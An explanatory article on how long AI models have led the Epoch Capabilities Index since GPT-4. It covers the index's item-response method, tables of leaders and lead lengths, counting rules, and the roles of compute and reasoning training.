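# How long AI models stay first on capability indices, and what that says about the pace of progress

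## What a capability index measures and what it means to lead one

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days. None of the 17 models that led the index after it, up to June 2026, stayed first for 100 days, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks.

The figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress and publishes the index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* credits the count to Jaeho Lee, a researcher there, and offers two interpretations: GPT-4 was an outlier that rival companies took a long time to match, and competition has become much fiercer since. How well the figures support either interpretation depends on how such an index scores models and what counts as leading it.

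A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually the share of tasks a model gets right.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark separates models only over a limited range of ability, as Epoch AI's published scores on three mathematics tests show. On GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, the first version of GPT-4 scored 92%, and GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released sixteen months later, scored 91%. On OTIS Mock AIME, a practice set for an American school competition, GPT-4 scored 1%. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that the index places six points below GPT-4, got the same score, and Claude 2, which also ranks below GPT-4, got 3%. By August 2025 GPT-5 had reached 91% on OTIS Mock AIME but 27% on FrontierMath, which has far harder problems. GSM8K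 had almost no room left for GPT-4's successors, and OTIS Mock AIME was too hard to sort GPT-4's contemporaries, so neither test gives a usable measure of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Epoch finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Also, two models can be compared directly only if someone has run both on the same benchmark, and often nobody has.

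Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching benchmarks together. If some models have results on both an old benchmark and a new one, those shared models reveal how much harder the new one is. A model with a result on only one of them can then take its place on a scale that covers both. The ECI applies this approach to data that Epoch keeps updating. (The paper's authors work at Epoch and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research and whose models the index ranks. The code is public.)

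### The statistical model

The idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each AI model *m* has one unknown, its capability *C*. Each benchmark *b* has two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. More capable models score higher, but the gains shrink as the score nears 100%, and models far below the difficulty level all score close to 0%.

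The slope sets how sharply the score climbs in between. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steeper benchmark therefore separates models of similar ability more clearly, but over a narrower range of the index.

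The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from a table of scores with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four in five of the table's 6,802 cells were blank. The scores still outnumbered the values to be estimated by about five to one. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit does not use release dates, companies or computing power, so the rise in scores over the years is a finding rather than an assumption.

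### A small example

Suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, and three models, A, B and C. A and B have results on both, while C has a result only on Hard.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| B | 88% | 73% | 80.5% |
| C | no result | 27% | 27% |

A and C look equal on plain averages. To place them properly, we first fix the scale by giving A 130 points and B 150. The remaining calculations are easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Log-odds equal the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty, so they turn the S-curve into a straight line.

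On Easy, A's log-odds are 0 and B's are about 2. Twenty points of capability raise the log-odds by 2, so the slope is 0.1. Since A scores exactly 50%, the difficulty of Easy equals A's capability, 130.

On Hard, the log-odds rise from about −3 for A to about 1 for B. That is a rise of 4 over twenty points, so the slope is 0.2. The log-odds reach zero five points below B, so the difficulty of Hard is 145. C's score of 27% on Hard corresponds to log-odds of about −1, which places C five points below that difficulty, at 140. C is therefore ten points ahead of A, and the formula gives it an expected score of 73% on Easy, where it has no result.

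The example has five scores and five unknowns (two difficulties, two slopes and C's capability), so the fit is exact. In the real table, the scores are inconsistent with one another, so the estimates fit them only approximately. C's position also depends on a single result. If C had scored 35% on Hard instead of 27%, its capability estimate would be 142. To reduce this risk, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

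### What a point on the scale means

Whoever builds the index has to choose its zero and unit, because the benchmark results don't determine them. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, since the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged.

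Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (which Anthropic released in June 2024) scored 1.81 and GPT-4 scored 1.60. Epoch AI set the ECI's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The conversion between the two scales is linear, like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The 0.84-unit gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 becomes 20 points, which puts GPT-4 at 125, about a point below the 126.2 in a later Epoch AI table based on more data.

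Ratios and percentages of index scores therefore have no meaning. GPT-5's 150 is 15% more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, yet on the original scale they differ by 46%. Differences between scores are meaningful because a ten-point gain changes the log-odds on a given benchmark by the same amount anywhere on the scale. In this sense, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. As a rough guide to size, Epoch notes that when the index launched, a five-point gain was associated with about a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

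That evenness depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-curve. One could stretch the upper part of the scale, bend all the curves to match, and get exactly the same expected scores. This would change the gaps between models but not their order. Determining which model leads, and for how many days, therefore requires weaker assumptions than measuring how far ahead it is.

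Reducing a model to a single number is the bigger simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They measured how well that number predicts actual benchmark results using R², which reaches 1 when the predictions are perfect. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. A programmer might therefore reasonably prefer a model that does not lead the index. The index also leaves out price and speed, which matter to most users.

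### Where the scores come from and how sure they are

By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the ECI drew on 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, counting the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath separately. It takes results for another 32 from outside leaderboards, such as those for ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam. The remaining 14 are mostly older tests, such as GSM8K and WinoGrande, and their results come from the developers' own reports.

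Developers can leave out the tests on which their models did badly. Epoch AI acknowledges this and, to reduce the bias, relies on its own runs and on independent leaderboards, which report results whatever the outcome. This helps less when developers tune their models to popular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. If so, the index overstates those models' capabilities.

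Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and tests with a known share of faulty questions so that the highest attainable score is 100%. When a model has several results on one benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch uses only the best one. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even with the same questions.

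The current index uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which produces a distribution of plausible capabilities for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch publishes the mean of that distribution as the model's score, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. (Epoch's methodology uses the strict term, credible interval, rather than the more common "confidence interval"; its tables use "CI".) GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, has a score of 161.7 and an interval from 159.0 to 164.9 in the later table from Epoch AI. If the statistical model is right, there is a 90% probability that the model's capability lies in that range. The interval accounts for noisy and missing results, but not for tuning to the tests or for a selection of benchmarks that happens to suit one company.

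Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch fixes their scores by definition. Fixing the scores doesn't make the two models' abilities any more certain. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two, so it includes the uncertainty about them. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models or benchmarks, so old scores can shift slightly.

### Leader, lead, handover, step and pace

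The leader on a given date is the highest-scoring model released by then. An example with four invented models illustrates the other terms.

| Model | Release | Score | Step | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 January | 140 | starting point | 100 days |
| Q | 1 March | 138 | never leads | none |
| R | 11 April | 145 | 5 points | 60 days |
| S | 10 June | 146 | 1 point | still running |

A lead is the number of days from a leader's release to the release of the next model that outscores it. Suppose model P leads for 100 days. Model Q comes out during that time but scores two points below P, so it doesn't affect the count. On 11 April, model R comes out and outscores P by five points. R's replacement of P is called a handover, and the five-point difference is its step. Model S then outscores R by one point, which also counts as a handover. The length of S's lead isn't final until a higher-scoring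 model comes out.

Pace is the number of index points the highest score rises per year. In this example, the highest score rises from 140 to 146 in 160 days, a pace of about 14 points a year. The highest score on the real index has risen at the same rate since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI gets its figure by fitting a straight line to the scores of successive leaders, a method that depends less on the first and last scores than the calculation above. A change of pace appears as a bend in that line. In an earlier edition of the scores, Epoch AI dated one such bend to April 2024, after which the highest score rose about 90% faster.

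The pace of progress and the length of leads can change independently. If Q had scored 142 instead of 138, it would have taken first place on 1 March, ending P's lead after 59 days instead of 100. The pace over the whole period would still have been 14 points a year.

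## The leads since GPT-4 and the rules used to count them

In the week of 8 July 2026, Epoch AI published Jaeho Lee's short study of the leads, according to its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At the time, Epoch AI had index scores for 168 models released since the start of 2023. The study starts with GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, because older models have few benchmark results, so their scores are noisy.

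GPT-4 stayed first until 29 February 2024, which Epoch gives as the release date of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Its lead was about 3.6 times as long as the next longest, the 98 days held by OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The next four models by length of lead were o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model (96 days), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84), GPT-5 (61) and o3-pro (58).

Lee acknowledges that the study can't rule out an earlier model having led for longer than GPT-4, because Epoch's public index has no scores for models from before 2023. (GPT-3, from May 2020, appears in the data without a score.) Epoch thinks a longer lead is unlikely, but it bases this on provisional scores that are very uncertain. The study also counts even the smallest gain in score as a handover. Several leads would have been "moderately" longer if it had required a statistically significant difference.

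The ranking is also retrospective, because it applies mid-2026 scores to models from 2023 onwards. The statistical method behind the index dates from 2025, so nobody could have looked up GPT-4's position on the index while GPT-4 was leading. The list therefore shows which models were ahead based on later evidence, which may differ from what users or developers believed at the time.

### The leaders in order

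Epoch AI gives durations for only the six longest leads. The other durations in the table below, and all the steps, are calculated from the release dates and scores in the data published with the study.

| Leader | Company | Released | Score | Step | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 125.82 | unknown | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.86 | 1.04 | 40 |
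| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.57 | 0.71 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.78 | 1.21 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 1.22 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.56 | 6.56 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.74 | 6.18 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 144.92 | 2.18 | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.10 | 2.18 | 55 |
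| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 148.04 | 0.94 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 1.96 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 | 0.48 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 | 2.95 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 | 1.29 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | 1.13 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.91 | 2.06 | 49 |
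| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 | 3.38 | still running |

The 15 completed leads after GPT-4's lasted a median of 49 days, which matches Epoch's "about seven weeks", and a mean of 52 days. Each lead begins on the day the previous one ends, so the mean is the length of the whole period (784 days, from 29 February 2024 to 23 April 2026) divided by 15. Any rule that counts more leaders in the same period therefore gives a lower mean.

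Epoch's study counts 17 leaders after GPT-4, but the published scores yield 16, so the table is one short. The missing model may be Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It falls 0.29 points short of GPT-5.5 Pro in the study's data, but the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch ranked it first at its debut, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. The refitted scores that Epoch used in September also put it first. But the study's text names GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader, so the 17 may instead include GPT-4 itself.

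If Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June, GPT-5.5 Pro led for 47 days and the median lead falls only from 49 days to 48. The Decoder's count also differs from Epoch's, but the difference matters little. The Decoder says the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, whereas Epoch counts Claude 3 Opus as the first of the 17.

The Decoder describes the jumps between leaders as faster but smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. The ten leaders after o1 had a median jump of two points. That is smaller than the jumps of o1-mini and o1, which together account for more than a third of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, but larger than the jumps just before o1-mini, when the four leaders from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about one point each. GPT-4's own jump can't be measured on this index because the model it replaced has no score.

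### Models outscored on the day they came out

Six models beat the existing leader but are missing from the table because a higher-scoring model came out on the same day. They are o1-preview, o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's total of 17 can't include all six.

Giving each of the six a lead of zero days would raise the number of completed leads from 15 to 21. That change in counting alone would lower the median lead from 49 days to 38 and the mean from 52 to 37.

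Leaving out the six zero-day leads seems the better choice. OpenAI released five of the six models, each on the same day as a higher-scoring model of its own. It launched GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, and GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Pro. If zero-day leads counted, a company could lower the median just by releasing one generation of models in several versions.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception, because a rival's model kept it out of first place. Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026 with a score of 155.55, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day with a score of 155.85. OpenAI therefore gets the whole 28-day lead on a difference of 0.3 points. If the scores had been reversed, Anthropic would have led from February to March 2026.

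### Whether any later lead reached 100 days

The claim that no model after GPT-4 stayed first for 100 days is less robust than the median lead length. O1 fell only two days short, and the start and end dates of its lead are both debatable.

o1's lead ended when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it. The study's data include an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March 2025 and a preview version dated 31 March. Lee's figure of 98 days for o1's lead fits the earlier date. Epoch AI gives the later date in its September analysis, which would lengthen o1's lead to 104 days and shorten Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 22 days to 16.

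The start date used for o1's lead, 17 December 2024, is the release date of a particular version of the model. Epoch AI also lists a publication date of 5 December, and counting from then until 25 March gives 110 days.

The length of a lead also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch describes o3-pro in its data as an enhanced version of o3, and o3-pro scored less than a point higher. GPT-5 Pro outscored GPT-5 by about half a point. Counting both Pro models as updates rather than new leaders would lengthen o3's lead to 113 days and GPT-5's to 103, but the median of the 13 remaining leads would still be 49 days.

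None of these changes brings a later model's lead close to 352 days. Even with o3 and o3-pro combined, GPT-4's lead is about three times as long as the runner-up's. The changes only invalidate the claim that every later lead lasted a two-digit number of days.

### Counting companies instead of models

Much bigger differences appear when the question is which company has the highest-scoring model. OpenAI was often its own successor. Of the 15 handovers after Claude 3 Opus took first place, eight were from one OpenAI model to another. Merging consecutive leaders from the same company gives this list:

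| Company | In front from | With | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
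| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | at least 180 |

GPT-4's lead is still the longest, but it is only 1.6 times as long as the next one, compared with 3.6 times when counting by model. The last row depends on whether Fable 5 took first place on 9 June 2026. If it did, OpenAI's lead ended after 180 days. On the scores published with the study, OpenAI was still in first place.

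OpenAI held first place for 615 of the 784 days from February 2024 to April 2026, or 78% of the time. Anthropic and Google together held it for the other 169 days. Rivals overtook OpenAI more than once, but Google's leads in 2025 each lasted no more than about three weeks.

This matters for The Decoder's two interpretations. If short leads show that competition has become fiercer, rivals should be ending them. Rivals ended seven of the 15. The rest ended because OpenAI released a better model, which a company may do for many reasons, including pressure from rivals who never reach first place. The number of days a model leads doesn't distinguish between these cases. The company count more directly measures how long competitors take to catch up, while the model count suits a customer who wants to know how long a newly chosen model will keep the highest score.

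Small events can change either count. Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 22 days between OpenAI leads of 194 and 216 days. If it hadn't, OpenAI would have led continuously for 432 days, from September 2024 to November 2025, longer than it did with GPT-4.

### Counting from the announcement

That hypothetical becomes the actual result under another rule, which dates models from their announcement. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Under this rule, o1 leads for 15 days, from 5 to 20 December, and o3 then leads for 172 days, until o3-pro arrives in June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro never leads, because its score is about two points below o3's.

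Under this rule, GPT-4's lead is only about twice as long as the next longest. Combining this rule with the company count produces the 432 days, and GPT-4's lead is no longer the longest.

There is a strong objection to dating o3's lead from December 2024, though. The version OpenAI showed then was not the one it released in April 2025, and the index score belongs to the April version. A December date would credit the earlier version with the later version's results. Customers also couldn't use the December version.

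Epoch AI's publication dates are also a poor basis for a general rule, because they often refer to a family of models rather than a specific version. For example, the September 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 132.71 but carries the family's publication date, 15 February 2024. Using that date would end GPT-4's lead two weeks early and put the September version in first place seven months before its release.

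Release dates avoid these errors, so they are the better choice for the main count. But a company may have had a capability for months before releasing it, so a lead counted this way reflects decisions about when to release as well as research. For example, o3 was released nearly four months after it was first demonstrated.

### When GPT-4's lead ended

GPT-4's lead may have been shorter than 352 days, because there are gaps in the data for the months in which it ended. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-4 Turbo, on 6 November 2023, but the data published with the study contain no score for that version. Epoch AI says it is most likely still trying to obtain more benchmark results when a model has no score. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4 Turbo took first place in November 2023. If it did, GPT-4 led for 237 days.

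By September 2026 the gap had closed. Epoch AI now scores the model at 125.98 and the original GPT-4 at 126.19. On these figures GPT-4 kept its lead by about 0.2 points, far less than the margin of error for either model.

The result also depends on which version of GPT-4 is counted. OpenAI released a second version in June 2023, which scores 121.73 in the study's data, about four points below the March version. Epoch uses the March version. Globaia, an organisation that plots Epoch's data on its website, lists GPT-4 at 122 in March 2023, which looks like the June version's score with the March date. With a score of 122, GPT-4 would clearly have lost first place to GPT-4 Turbo.

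There is a smaller gap in the data for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose first version, from 15 February 2024, has no score. The May 2024 version scored 127.12, higher than both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. If the February version was as capable as the May one, GPT-4's lead ended after 338 days and Claude 3 Opus never led. The date of Claude 3 Opus is also uncertain by a few days. Epoch uses 29 February 2024, the date in the version's name, but lists 4 March as the publication date. Using 4 March would make GPT-4's lead 356 days.

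GPT-4's lead therefore plausibly lasted between 237 and 356 days. Even the lowest figure is 2.4 times o1's 98-day lead, so GPT-4 remains an outlier among individual models. GPT-4 Turbo makes no difference when leads are counted by company, because it also came from OpenAI.

### Whether a leader must be available

In all these counts, a model is either released or not, but some developers give a model to selected customers first. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Epoch AI notes that partner organisations had been using it before any public release. An early version appears in the study's data with no release date or index score, so it couldn't be ranked. If it had received an April date and a score above GPT-5.5 Pro's, it could have taken first place even though most people couldn't use it.

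In the study, a model keeps first place even if its developer takes it off the market for two or three weeks. If only available models counted, the runner-up would be first during that time, and one lead would be split into two. The absence would also remove roughly a third or more of a typical seven-week lead.

Which rule is better depends on the purpose. For someone tracking the technical frontier, a withdrawn model should still count because it shows what its developer can build. A customer choosing a model would want it excluded. Epoch's rule fits the first purpose better and is easier to apply, since release dates are public and the extent of access often isn't.

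### Leaders since June 2026

The scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 add one lead to the list. Claude Fable 5 leads from 9 June with 162.48, 0.77 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. It is the first Anthropic model to lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost first place in September 2024. Two models released in July scored lower: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 161.06, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 161.59.

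Two releases in early September ended that run. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 66 on a separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Fable 5 had scored 62 on that index, so Fable 5.1 probably outscored it on Epoch's index too. Two days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which set a record on Epoch's index, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. Epoch's September 2026 page on the model gives its score as 167.

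Fable 5 therefore led for 84 days if Fable 5.1 overtook it, and for 86 if only GPT-6 Astra did. Both are well above the median and close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 84 days. If Fable 5.1 did take first place, its lead lasted two days, the shortest on the list. The median is 48 days in the first case and 49 in the second, so the summer's unusually long lead hardly affects it.

If Globaia is right, GPT-6 Astra has also lost first place. Globaia's page gives the highest score on Epoch's index as 174, seven points above GPT-6 Astra's, but doesn't name the model. Globaia also says first place has passed from one company to another 12 times. By the dates above, there had been nine such changes through Fable 5, and GPT-6 Astra's was the tenth. If Globaia counts the same way, there have been two more since.

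## Why some leads last months and others weeks

When a rival's model ends a lead, the length of the lead is roughly

$$\text{lead} \approx \frac{\text{head start}}{\text{rivals' pace}}$$

How long a lead lasts depends on the leader's head start and its rivals' pace. The head start is the gap in points between the leader and the best model from any other company. The rivals' pace is how many points a year those other companies add to their best score. If a leader is five points ahead and its rivals gain ten points a year, the lead should last about six months. The leading company's own progress doesn't affect this estimate, because a model's score stays the same after release, apart from small refits.

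Doubling the head start prolongs a lead as much as halving the rivals' pace does. A lead that lasts months can therefore mean that the leader was exceptionally far ahead or that its rivals were slow, and its length alone doesn't show which.

### GPT-4: far ahead, or slow rivals?

Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8. GPT-4's highest-scoring rival of 2023 was Claude Instant, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model, at 120.9. (Anthropic's larger Claude 2 scored 119.4, but the two Claude models' uncertainty intervals overlap almost entirely.) When Anthropic released the scored version of Claude Instant on 9 August 2023, GPT-4 had led for 148 days and was still 4.9 points ahead.

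How long should 4.9 points last? According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the highest score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Applying both rates to GPT-4's rivals gives these results:

| Rivals' pace | Time to close 4.9 points | GPT-4's whole lead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 225 days | 373 days |
| 15 points a year | 120 days | 268 days |
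| What happened | 204 days | 352 days |

The slower rate comes closer. Starting from Claude 2 in July instead gives 414 and 276 days, with the actual figure again in between.

By this calculation, the slower pace of 2023 accounts for roughly 100 of GPT-4's 352 days. If its rivals had improved at the later rate, GPT-4 would still have led for about nine months, nearly three times as long as o1. Its head start therefore seems to explain more of its long lead than the slower pace of its rivals does.

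That conclusion depends on how good rivals' models were in March 2023, though, and there is little data on this. The best-scoring rival on the day of GPT-4's release was Meta's LLaMA-65B, at 109.4, which would make GPT-4's initial head start 16.5 points. But the early Claude models and Google's PaLM have no scores, and any of them may have been better than LLaMA-65B, so 16.5 points is an upper limit. If the head start was that large, rivals gained about 18 points a year during GPT-4's lead, which isn't slow. If an unscored model was much closer to GPT-4, the head start was smaller and rivals gained more slowly.

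Rivals also progress in jumps, whereas the formula assumes they progress smoothly. After Claude Instant, no scored rival beat 120.9 for over six months. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored 117.9 in November 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 116.7 in December, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 120.8 on 26 February 2024. Three days later, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.9. The gap had stayed at five points until then, so the length of the lead depended on the date of a single release. If Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus two months later, GPT-4 would have led for another 40 days, until OpenAI's own April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo outscored it.

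### What GPT-4's head start consisted of

The most visible part is computing power. Epoch AI estimates how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, were used to train a model. Its estimate for GPT-4 is about 2.1 × 10²⁵, by far the highest among the 2023 models for which it gives a figure.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
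| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 3.9 | 119.4 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 | 111.4 |
| Llama 2-70B | Meta | July 2023 | 0.81 | 113.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | December 2023 | 0.77 | 117.8 |

OpenAI used more than five times as much compute for GPT-4 as Anthropic did for Claude 2, and 26 times as much as Meta did for Llama 2-70B. These figures are uncertain. Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-4 "likely" and its estimate for Claude 2 "speculative", and it has no estimate for Claude Instant or Gemini 1.0 Pro.

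Rivals couldn't close such a gap quickly. Training at this scale means paying for thousands of specialised chips, keeping them working together for months, and collecting enough good text. The first rival models with compute estimates at or above GPT-4's came out 15 to 16 months after it: Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and Llama 3.1-405B and Mistral Large 2 that July. Anthropic and Google may have reached that level earlier, but Claude 3 Opus and the Gemini models have no compute estimates.

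Compute can't fully explain how long leads last, however. Falcon-180B took about as much compute to train as Claude 2 but scored eight points lower. Mixtral 8x7B took a fifth as much as Falcon-180B and scored six points higher. Data and training methods evidently made a large difference, and rivals had to acquire those too.

Rivals also learned to reach the same scores with less compute. In September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, which outscored GPT-4 by three points with about a third of its training compute. Three months later Microsoft's Phi-4 outscored GPT-4 by five points with less than a twentieth. Developers may have tuned these open-weight models to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gain, but a twentyfold reduction is so large that much of it would probably remain after correcting for this. A lead based on compute therefore shrinks both because rivals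 get more chips and because they need fewer of them to reach the same score.

By 2025 the biggest training run no longer guaranteed first place. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, took an estimated 18 times as much compute as GPT-4 but never ranked first. It scored 137.6, five points below o1. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took nearly as much compute as GPT-4.5 and scored 139.1, and it never ranked first either.

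### How reasoning training spread

o1-mini and o1 owed their large steps, 6.6 and 6.2 points, to a new training method. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards the successful attempts, to teach these models to reason.

OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024 with a lead of 7.6 points over its best rival, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 135.2. At 15 points a year, rivals would have needed about six months to close that gap, but they took a little over three.

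| Date | Best rival of o1 | Score | Points behind o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 135.2 | 7.6 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 139.7 | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 141.8 | 0.9 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 144.9 | 2.2 ahead |

The best rival score rose by nearly ten points in 98 days, a rate of about 36 points a year. That is more than twice Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the highest score.

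R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows why this gap closed so much faster than GPT-4's. It came out 130 days after o1-mini and outscored it by three points. DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 model, released in late December 2024, which scored 133.0. According to Epoch AI, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 about 3.5 × 10²⁴ in total, so reasoning training raised the score by nearly seven points with about 6% more compute. A company that already had a good conventional model could add reasoning without building a larger cluster of chips.

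Other developers may have already been working on similar methods when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, or they may have found the method easy to reproduce once they knew it worked. The scores fit both explanations. Either way, OpenAI's advantage from a better training method didn't last as long as its advantage from GPT-4's mix of compute, data and experience.

The spread of reasoning training also made the rivals' pace look faster than they could sustain. Much of the ten-point rise came from adopting one method, which a company can do only once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes the leading developers' increasing focus on reinforcement learning. Once they all used it, none could gain six points on the others just by introducing it. Between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, no new leader outscored the previous one by more than 3.4 points.

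### When the leader replaces itself

The formula applies only when a rival ends the lead. In eight of the 15 completed leads after GPT-4's, OpenAI replaced its own model, so the length of the lead depended on when OpenAI chose to release the next one. To see how long rivals took in those cases, we can keep counting until another company outscored the same model.

| OpenAI model | Days in first place | Days until a rival outscored it | Rival model |
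|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 34 | 72 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| o1-mini | 96 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| o3 | 55 | 216 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| o3-pro | 58 | 161 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 103 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 56 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 28 | 70 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 49 | 84 | Claude Opus 4.8 |

(GPT-5.2 Pro has the same figure twice because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex.)

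For the other seven leaders, the two counts are the same by definition. Across all 15, leaders spent a median of 49 days in first place, while rivals took a median of 72 days to outscore them. Four of the 15 stayed ahead of every rival for more than 100 days, and GPT-4 still has the longest lead, at 352 days.

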